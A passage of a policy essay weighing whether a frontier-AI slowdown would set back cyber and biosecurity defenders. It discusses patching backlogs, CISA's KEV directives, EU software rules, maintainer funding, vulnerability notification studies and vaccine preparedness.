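Defenders could also use a delay to get more out of existing models. In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won't Slow Adoption*, Maya Mikhailov, who heads Savvi AI, says most business customers "aren't even using the state-of-the-art models to begin with". If defenders are like these customers, they could improve a lot without a new model.

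Unlike these customers, Mozilla and the Glasswing partners searched their code with one of the best models available. They have the most to lose from a delay, because running an old model over the same code again would probably find fewer new flaws each time.

Volunteers could gain more from the models they already have. If existing agents raised maintainers' output from 100 fixes a month to 400 by writing and testing patches, and no new reports arrived, maintainers would clear the 4,458 unfixed flaws in about 11 months. There were also roughly 28,000 candidate flaws that nobody had reviewed or sent to a maintainer. If half of those are real, fixing them would take almost three more years. So these volunteers would still have flaws to fix after a one-year delay.

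A delay could free computing power and make existing models cheaper to run, which would help projects that already want to use them. It wouldn't automatically lead to wider use, because a town with no IT staff would still need somebody to set up the agent and supervise it.

### Delays of many years

Some people want a delay much longer than a year. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a reply to Amodei's November essay, Lifland (2026) says on behalf of the AI Futures Project that "many years of slowdown are required" to make the risk very small. He favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then trying to negotiate an international slowdown.

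The backlog argument does not hold for a ten-year delay, because maintainers would work through the reports now waiting in less than four years. Existing models would keep finding flaws after that, but fewer and fewer would be as valuable as those a better model could find. Under the assumptions used for tuberculosis, a ten-year delay would cause up to ten times as many deaths as a one-year delay, or 500,000. The figure would be lower if researchers found a design without the newer models. In the example of the AI developer, monitoring would cover everything after 15 months, and any further delay would help only with research and other safeguards.

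Lifland, however, argues that nobody is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. His argument doesn't rely on slow adoption. If he is right, a long delay may be worth what defenders would lose, but that loss would no longer be small.

### Carlsmith's comparison of risks

Carlsmith tries to weigh such a cost against the danger the delay would reduce. His essay discusses "capability restraint", which means slowing or limiting AI development so that safety work can keep up. He writes that even a perfectly managed slowdown implies "delaying whatever unique benefits safe forms of potentially-dangerous AI development would allow for".

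Carlsmith assumes that safe superintelligence would eliminate other risks, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, so each year of delay exposes civilisation to them for another year. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1% a year, and an average person's risk of dying at about 0.75% a year. By his calculation, delay is worthwhile as long as each extra year lowers the risk from misaligned AI by more than this background risk. That requires a reduction of between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year, depending on whether the background risk is civilisation's or an individual's. He thinks safety research could achieve this for at least a few years.

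According to Carlsmith, the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today and puts their average annual risk of death at 2.5%. These assumptions make a delay much harder to justify, and Bostrom concludes that a slowdown should last a few years at most. Carlsmith thinks 2.5% is too high and gives great weight to future generations.

Defences affect the calculation by changing the background risk. If defenders used weaker AI tools to cut that risk from 0.1% to 0.08% a year during the slowdown, the delay would have to achieve a fifth less to be worthwhile. If AI made biological attacks easier and the risk rose to 0.2%, the delay would have to achieve twice as much. Carlsmith acknowledges both possibilities and warns that defences against biological catastrophe "may not improve fast enough to compensate".

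The calculation leaves out adoption, because it assumes protection is complete once safe superintelligence exists. Carlsmith thinks the years afterwards could still be dangerous. If people and institutions adopted only enough of superintelligence's defences to remove half the background risk, the bar would fall from 0.1 to 0.05 points a year. Slow adoption that eventually reached everyone would not lower the bar over a long horizon, because it would only postpone the loss.

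### What supporters of pacing say about defence

The July letter *Pacing the Frontier* gives the chance to "develop security measures" as one reason to buy time. It does not discuss the defensive tools that a delay would postpone, or how quickly defenders adopt the tools they have.

Some signatories are more specific. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, quoted by Mowshowitz, would use slower development partly for "getting civilizational biosecurity preparedness in order". Dean Ball of OpenAI has in mind a temporary slowdown to "a rate of progress that is still much faster than even today's rate". Under Ball's version, defenders would still get new models faster than they do now and would lose only the additional tools that a runaway acceleration might have produced.

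Samuel Hammond, who supports pacing, comes closest to making the argument from adoption. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Hammond says that human frictions used to create buffers between model releases, which gave people time to strengthen their infrastructure. He thinks progress has begun to outpace people's ability to adapt, and cites the "narrow window for cyber defenders to prepare for open weight versions of Mythos". He wants developers and governments to create artificial buffers. His proposal assumes that defenders would use the extra time, and the patching records only partly support that assumption.

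Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks the letter is too mild, doubts that defences matter once AI systems are seriously improving themselves. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes him on the "utter futility" of human security measures at that point. If he is right, the fact that a delay would postpone those measures doesn't count against it, nor does the extra time to develop them count in its favour.

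Amodei acknowledges that slower AI progress would harm people. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

### Critics who say that restrictions disarm defenders

Jaya Baloo, the chief operating and security officer of Aisle, the company that used AI to find flaws in OpenSSL, states this view most strongly. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* (2026), she warns of "slowing defenders more effectively than adversaries". She points out that defenders need the same abilities as attackers, because they can't judge how urgent a flaw is without understanding how someone would exploit it. She also cites the 1990s export controls on encryption, which she thinks mainly delayed defenders.

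Aisle has a commercial interest in access to good models, and Baloo is talking about restrictions on who may use a finished model. Those restrictions can leave attackers with tools that defenders lack. A worldwide delay in development would hold back both sides, but a delay in only some countries could have the effect she fears.

Her account of defenders' problems also partly supports premise 2. She describes defenders as always short of time, people and tools, and says attackers rarely have to worry about budgets or procurement. A better model supplies a tool and may save time, but a hospital still needs the money and approval to use it.

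The best-known opponents of a slowdown make arguments that don't depend on how quickly defenders adopt new tools. According to The Indian Express, President Trump's administration gives priority to American dominance over China, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg says companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe.

Some security practitioners doubt that a slowdown would work but don't think defenders need new inventions. In SC Media's *Trump pushes back on Anthropic CEO's call for an AI slowdown*, Derek Banks of Black Hills Information Security says that AI agents have so far used known techniques, only faster and on a larger scale. He says the defence is "the same fundamentals the industry has under invested in for years". Diana Kelley of Noma Security names several of these, including giving each system only the access it needs and dividing networks into separate parts. Organisations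 already had the tools to do both before anyone proposed a delay, and could still do both during one.

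## Policies that speed adoption directly

Governments, insurers and AI companies can try to speed up the slow stages of adoption, whether or not frontier AI is delayed. Browser defaults and compulsory two-factor authentication spread quickly because, in each case, one company controlled something that many people needed. Where no single company has that control, somebody has to order, pay or persuade thousands of separate owners to act, and there is less evidence that this works.

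### Deadlines for patching

In November 2021, CISA created the KEV catalogue through *BOD 22-01*, a binding operational directive that required civilian agencies of the US government to fix each flaw in the catalogue by a deadline. From 2022, the deadline was usually three weeks. Other organisations could use the catalogue but did not have to.

*A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) measured the effect of CISA's order using Bitsight's scans of more than a million organisations. On average, organisations fixed 40% of the flaws in the catalog by CISA's deadline. Agencies under the order were 63% more likely than other organisations to meet the deadline, though Bitsight's announcement of the study put the figure at 56%. If the other organisations met about 40% of deadlines, the agencies met between 62% and 65%.

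According to CISA's own figures through 2023, reported in SecurityWeek's *Faster Patching Pace Validates CISA’s KEV Catalog Initiative*, the number of KEV flaws exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72% at federal agencies. It fell by only 31% among local governments and operators of critical infrastructure, which the patching order did not cover. If the agencies would have improved by 31% without the order, every 100 long-exposed flaws would have become 69. They became 28 instead, so the order would account for removing about 59% of those 69. This estimate is rough because federal agencies usually have more staff and money than local governments.

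Both comparisons favour deadlines, even though the directive was weakly enforced. According to SecurityWeek, agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for being late. Neither comparison shows whether agencies fixed these flaws sooner by leaving others open for longer. A team that can make 100 fixes a month will still make 100 under a deadline, but in a different order. The new order helps if the flaws with deadlines are the dangerous ones, as those in the KEV catalogue usually are.

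### Three days, or twelve hours

CISA replaced the directive in June 2026, partly because AI was increasing the number of known flaws. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* lists the four questions agencies ask about each flaw under the new directive, BOD 26-04: whether outsiders can reach the machine, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether an attacker could automate every step of the attack, and whether the attacker would gain total or only partial control. In the worst case, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must check whether somebody has already broken in. The least urgent flaws can wait until the machine's next major upgrade.

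The directive therefore lets agencies postpone a lot of work. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency, 1% of flaws fell under the three-day limit and 60% could wait for an upgrade. CISA hopes the delay will free enough time to fix the urgent flaws. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalogue, expects three-day deadlines to come up often and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

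Nobody can check this yet, because the deadlines take effect on 7 December 2026 (Mondaq, *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*). FedRAMP (2026) will impose matching rules on cloud suppliers from the same date. CISA already sets very short deadlines in individual cases. On Tuesday 27 October, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported an order that left agencies two days.

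The four questions also leave gaps. Sistany points out that three of them estimate how likely an outsider is to find and use the flaw, so a serious design mistake in an internal system goes to the bottom of the list. Attackers can read the criteria too. CISA admits that the directive concentrates on the edge of the network. In Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”* (2026), the agency explains that intruders already inside mostly use stolen passwords and bad settings, and it recommends stricter configuration, divided networks and stronger logins to counter them.

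India's national response team goes further, expecting organisations to patch an exploited flaw in an internet-facing system within 12 hours, an exposed critical flaw within a day and other high-severity flaws within five days. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Patch Responsibility Remains Up for Grabs as AI Unearths Decades of Flaws*, Andrey Lukashenkov of the security company Vulners says such deadlines are hard for a global company to meet because of time zones and approval chains, and may encourage rushed fixes. A faulty update can cause widespread disruption, as in July 2024, when one from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers and grounded flights around the world.

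There are also good reasons to hurry. Itai Goldman of Miggo Security writes in SC Media that his team used Claude Code to help turn a patch for the website software Drupal into a working attack in 51 minutes. Few organisations can test and install a patch that fast. Goldman recommends measuring how long a system stays exploitable as well as how long it stays unpatched. Suppose two companies each take four days to install a patch, but one blocks access to the vulnerable page after four hours. Their patching times would be the same, although one was exposed for 24 times as long. Miggo sells this kind of protection, but a 12-hour rule would be much easier to meet safely if it made this distinction. BOD 26-04 already does so partly, by giving agencies more time to patch a machine they have taken off the internet.

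### Duties on the companies that make software

A deadline for users can't help if the vendor hasn't written a patch. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report an actively exploited vulnerability within 24 hours and give fuller details within 72, even for products that were already on sale. From 11 December 2027, they will also have to fix flaws without delay and support most products with security updates for at least five years. Where it makes sense, those updates will have to install automatically unless the user opts out. This could do for cheap routers and cameras something like what silent updates did for Chrome, but the results won't be measurable for years.

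Sistany objects that a vendor that finds a flaw, rates it as serious and ships the product anyway has nothing to report until somebody exploits the flaw. A compliance specialist replied that vendors have a good reason to fix known flaws early, to avoid the 24-hour report. Sistany accepts that this may change which flaws vendors fix first. But the incentive doesn't give them more programmers, and it directs effort towards flaws that outsiders could easily find.

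If vendors had to report every serious flaw they know about, the easiest way to comply would be to stop looking. A regulator can see an attack, but it usually can't see what a company's engineers knew. BOD 26-04 avoids this problem for federal agencies. Its clock can start when an agency's own scan finds a flaw, because CISA had already required agencies to send scan results to a shared dashboard and would notice if an agency scanned less. No similar record exists for vendors. Sistany offers a way to test this argument. If a government imposed such a duty without an independent record, the companies covered should start to find fewer flaws.

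Michael Price of VulnCheck, also quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, thinks duties on producers can improve security broadly but may slow innovation. He would still like more regulation in the United States, where users do much of the work of defending themselves against insecure products.

### Liability, insurance and purchasing

A vendor that ships software with a known flaw saves time, while its customers bear the risk. Courts could make the vendor pay for some of the resulting harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A document in which a vendor rated a flaw and postponed the fix would be strong evidence against it. But a court can act only after somebody has been harmed, and a vendor that fears creating such documents may again prefer not to look for flaws.

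Insurers could charge careless vendors more, but they would need to know which vendors are careless. Sistany proposes measuring this by the share of confirmed flaws that a vendor fixes before a release. A vendor that confirms 200 flaws and fixes 150 scores 75%. The score is easy to manipulate. If the vendor narrowed its scan and confirmed only 160 flaws, the same 150 fixes would score 94%. Vendors would therefore also have to publish what they scanned. No vendor publishes such a score today.

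Large customers can ask for the figure before they buy, without waiting for a law or an insurer. BOD 26-04 directs agencies to review their contracts, which Sistany considers the fastest available way to influence what vendors ship. However, a small hospital has much less bargaining power than the US government.

### Paying for maintainers' time

Volunteers who maintain software have no customers pressing them and often earn nothing from the project. The encryption library OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations before 2014, although a large part of the web depended on it. After the discovery that year of Heartbleed, a severe flaw in OpenSSL, technology companies paid for two full-time developers. The project was much better run afterwards, but nobody ran a comparison to show how much of the improvement was due to the money.

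Lbath and colleagues advise funders to prioritize reviews, patches and backports over further findings. They label this as their own deduction, not tested against the records. The sums need not be large. If each of the 4,458 unfixed reports from Anthropic took a paid programmer two days, the backlog would take about 40 person-years, or roughly $6 million at $150,000 a year. The two-day figure is a guess, and hiring is harder than finding the money because few people know any one project well enough to change it safely.

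New helpers can also be a security risk. In 2024, a programmer discovered a hidden back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux. Somebody using the name Jia Tan had spent about two years helping the tool's overworked maintainer, gained control of releases, and then added the back door. Funding people the project already trusts avoids some of this risk.

### Early access, and help with using it

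Glasswing gave large vendors a head start, and Mosk's results suggest that they used it to fix many more flaws. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) argues that access alone will do little for the worst-defended hospitals, water companies and ports. It proposes a three-part programme modelled on Operation Warp Speed.

Direct help with adoption has three parts. The first is deciding whom to help. A programme could start with organisations that reach many others, such as a cloud provider or a security contractor with thousands of customers, or with sectors where failures would do the most harm, such as electricity, water and transport. The second is turning a model into a tool for a particular kind of organisation. The US health research agency ARPA-H is spending more than $40 million on automated patching for hospitals, and one of its teams is building a simulated hospital to test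 the tools in. The third is sending engineers to work alongside the staff, because a utility that has never supervised an AI agent can't learn to do so from a manual.

Ee and Kraprayoon acknowledge that early access has drawbacks. Everyone else waits longer for the model's benefits, outsiders find it harder to check the developer's claims, and the developer decides who counts as a worthy defender. They also think the defenders' head start will be short.

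Their programme is still a proposal, and nobody has measured what early access does for a water company. A better model might reduce the need for engineers on site, but somebody would still have to choose the first recipients and pay them to take part.

### Telling owners that they are vulnerable

Some owners haven't patched their systems because they don't know they need to. Researchers have tested notifying them in controlled experiments, which makes notification the best-studied of these policies.

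After Heartbleed, Durumeric and colleagues searched the internet for machines that still had the flaw, randomly divided their operators into two groups, and emailed one group first. About eight days later, 39.5% of that group had patched, compared with 26.8% of the other. In a 2016 study of several other security problems, Li and colleagues found that writing directly to the owner with details worked best. This persuaded an additional 11% to act, but most of those contacted still did nothing. In an earlier experiment on hacked websites, Vasek and Moore found that a detailed report helped but a brief one did not.

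In 2023, CISA warned the owners of 1,754 devices that were vulnerable to ransomware, and about half of the devices were later patched, taken offline or otherwise protected. That looks far better than the results of the experiments, but without a control group, nobody knows how many of the owners would have acted without a warning. In the Heartbleed study, more than a quarter of the operators patched without receiving any email.

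Warnings cost almost nothing, so even a gain of 11 or 13 percentage points makes them well worth sending. They can't do much for an owner who already knows about the flaw but has no staff or no safe time to fix it. The machines still unfixed after a warning are therefore probably harder to fix than the others.

### Technical measures with the best evidence

Owners and vendors also have to decide what to adopt. Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 technical measures. For a strong grade, somebody must have measured an improvement in security in real use, and the finding must have been repeated by a second organisation or have held up over several years. A result that comes only from the company selling the product doesn't qualify. One measure received a strong grade, six a moderate one and eight a weak one. The table shows some of them:

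| Measure | Best result | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe languages | Memory errors fell from 76% to below 20% of Android vulnerabilities | Strong |
| Removing unneeded code | Tailoring the Linux kernel removed 50–85% of what an attacker could reach | Moderate |
| Walls between parts of a program | Reports of one kind of Chrome bug fell from nine to two in six months | Moderate |
| Updates on by default | Half of vulnerable machines patched in 27 days instead of 41 | Moderate |
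| AI patches with human review | Maintainers merged 69% of one programme's patches | Moderate |
| AI for detecting intrusions | 80% precision over 120 days, according to a vendor | Weak |
| Isolating machines that can't be patched | No measurement | Weak |
| Limiting who may use an AI model | No measured effect on misuse | Weak |

A weak grade means the evidence is weak, but the measure itself may still work well. Cutting an old hospital scanner off from the internet makes it harder to attack, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. This lack of evidence is a problem for BOD 26-04, which relies largely on such measures inside the network. Nobody has tested any of the 15 measures against attackers who use AI.

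The better-supported measures are mostly old, and most work without a frontier model. Unlike faster patching, they also limit the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet, by exposing less of a program's code or isolating its parts from each other.

### Promising to buy a vaccine

For vaccines, a promise to buy can serve the same purpose as a large customer's demands. The US government made such promises for anthrax and smallpox vaccines through Project BioShield. In 2007, donors took a different approach to pneumococcal disease, a common cause of fatal pneumonia in children, by pledging $1.5 billion to top up the price of a suitable vaccine for poor countries. In return, manufacturers agreed to a low long-term price. They received the subsidy only for doses that countries ordered, so they couldn't profit from a vaccine that nobody wanted.

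By 2020, when the economists Kremer, Levin and Snyder reviewed the scheme, the vaccines had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. The vaccines would have saved some of those children without the subsidy, so these figures don't measure the subsidy's effect. The leading candidates were already in late development when donors promised the subsidy, so it probably mainly affected how many doses companies made for poor countries and how soon, which are the stages premise 2 is about. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, complained that most of the money went to two large companies for products they would have developed anyway.

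A promise to buy a vaccine is less useful when nobody knows how to make it. If the vaccine fails, the buyer may keep its money, as the US government largely did with VaxGen, but it still has no vaccine to give people.

### Preparing for the first hundred days

The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 countries backed in 2021, aims to have vaccines, drugs and tests ready for use within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine took 342 days, and 216 even without its phase 3 trial, so the target requires companies to finish much of the work before an outbreak starts. The mission's secretariat reports on progress every year and has repeatedly said that drugs and tests are further behind than vaccines.

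Developing prototype vaccines is one way to prepare. About 25 families of viruses are known to infect people. If researchers design and test a vaccine against one virus in each family, they can adapt that vaccine when a related virus appears, as Moderna did with its work on MERS. CEPI, an international fund for epidemic vaccines, supports this approach.

Two Ebola outbreaks in Uganda show how much sooner a vaccine trial can start when researchers prepare in advance. Both involved the Sudan species of the virus, for which there was no licensed vaccine. In 2022, the first trial doses arrived 79 days after the government declared the outbreak, when it was almost over. Researchers then kept the candidate vaccine and the trial plan ready. When the virus returned in January 2025, they began vaccinating people in a trial four days after the declaration. Preparation had removed almost all of the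 delay in starting the trial, but the outbreak had only about a dozen confirmed cases, too few to show whether the vaccine worked. A shortage of cases can slow any vaccine trial.

Standing arrangements also help drug trials. Britain's RECOVERY trial used research staff already working in the country's public hospitals. It enrolled its first Covid-19 patient in March 2020 and within 100 days had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Doctors had used the drug for decades, but it took a large trial to settle whether it worked against Covid-19. Many countries ran dozens of trials that were too small to answer the question.

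A trial network, an idle production line or a prototype vaccine costs money every year and may never be used. Governments find this kind of spending the easiest to cut.

### American policy since 2025

In May 2025, the US health department cancelled more than $700 million in awards to Moderna for pandemic influenza vaccines. In August it began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. It also put $500 million into a platform based on whole inactivated viruses, an older method. That method generally requires manufacturers to grow each new virus, which makes it harder to start production within days of reading a genetic sequence.

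The FDA's national priority vouchers, introduced in June 2025, aim for a decision on selected drugs in one to two months instead of ten to twelve. But review takes only about a tenth of a vaccine's usual development time, and a reviewer who hurries may miss a rare harm. The FDA's leaders also made some vaccine approvals slower. In May 2025, they said they would want new placebo-controlled trials before approving updated Covid-19 boosters for healthy people under 65.

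These decisions had little to do with AI, but they probably changed how soon Americans would get a vaccine in the next pandemic more than a few months of AI progress would. A better model could design a new mRNA vaccine in a day, but production would still have to wait until someone funded the factory.

### Do these policies replace faster AI?

Suppose that, as in the earlier illustration, a defence takes ten years to reach everybody, with adoption rising in a straight line. A policy then cuts this to five years. The table gives total protection in full-adoption years:

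| Horizon (years) | Ten-year adoption | With a one-year delay | Five-year adoption | With a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 2.50 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 4.05 | 7.50 | 6.50 |

Over five years, the policy doubles the loss from the delay, from 0.45 to 0.90, because more people adopt the invention within that period, which makes inventing it earlier more valuable. In this sense, faster adoption and faster AI are complements. The argument that a delay matters little because adoption is slow therefore weakens as adoption improves.

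In the same table, total protection over five years is 1.60 with both the policy and the delay, compared with 1.25 with neither. The combination gives more protection over any horizon longer than about three and a half years. So a government could more than make up for a one-year delay by speeding up adoption, even though the delay would lose more protection than it would without the policy. Speeding up adoption without the delay would protect people best against this danger, if nothing else were at stake.

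A capacity limit works similarly. Paying maintainers to make more fixes doesn't change how much harm a delay does while they still have a long backlog of serious flaws, but increases that harm once the backlog is gone. Sistany similarly argues that additional effort currently achieves less when spent on finding flaws than on fixing them. This is a reason for a company not to add a fifth scanner, but not a reason to go without one.

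Other policies make new discoveries less valuable. If a hospital divides its network so that an intruder can reach only a tenth of its machines, each unpatched flaw does less damage, and so does a delay in finding it. Memory-safe languages and strong logins have a similar effect. A prototype vaccine can also substitute for a better AI model when the next virus belongs to a familiar family. These measures reduce the harm caused by a delay in discovery, while faster patching, larger factories and standing trial networks increase it.

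A government that expects a slowdown therefore has a particular reason to invest in measures that contain damage. It still has good reason to pay for faster patching, because most flaws that attackers use today are already known, and patching them faster helps even before any new model arrives.

### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, rather than restrict AI models. Their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute compares restrictions on AI with the control of nuclear weapons. Controlling nuclear weapons was enormously expensive, but it could work because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They see no such obstacle for AI, because the methods are widely known and open-weight models are only months behind the leading ones. To keep a dangerous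 ability from spreading, a government would have to restrict open models, then access to commercial ones, and perhaps eventually what researchers may publish.

They also regard restriction as brittle. One cheaper way of training models could defeat it and leave a society that had neglected other defences badly exposed. Resilience spreads protection over many separate measures, including most of those described here, and also helps against attackers who don't use AI. They cite as a precedent automated testing software, which for years has found flaws at a scale no person can match. Although anybody could download it, it became mainly a tool for defenders. They admit that the early internet was less reassuring, since teenagers could knock major shopping sites offline before defences caught up.

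Most of this argument is about who may release or use a finished model. A general slowdown in development would not need permanent control over every copy, although it would face the same problem if some countries refused to join. Narayanan and Kapoor would also accept mild measures, and write that testing models before release could give defenders more time if governments did it well.

Experts have recommended resilience for decades, however, and governments have repeatedly failed to pay for it. In 1997, a US presidential commission called for better protection of critical infrastructure against cyberattack. Public health advisers asked for larger stockpiles and spare manufacturing capacity long before Covid-19. Someone who favours restrictions can reasonably argue that resilience is no substitute for them, because governments have neglected it for 30 years and might adopt restrictions this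 year.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede much of this. They call the government's record on resilience underwhelming and explain why politicians find restrictions tempting. A president can restrict a few AI companies with one order, and the burden falls on the companies that created the risk. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies over many years. They conclude that policymakers will later be forced into measures that cost more and work less well unless they start investing heavily.

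The neglect also weakens the case for delay, since defenders who get an extra year but no money or staff may do little with it. But resilience policy has had some success. The directive that created the KEV catalogue needed no new law and imposed no fines, yet federal agencies met far more of its deadlines than organisations that were free to ignore it.
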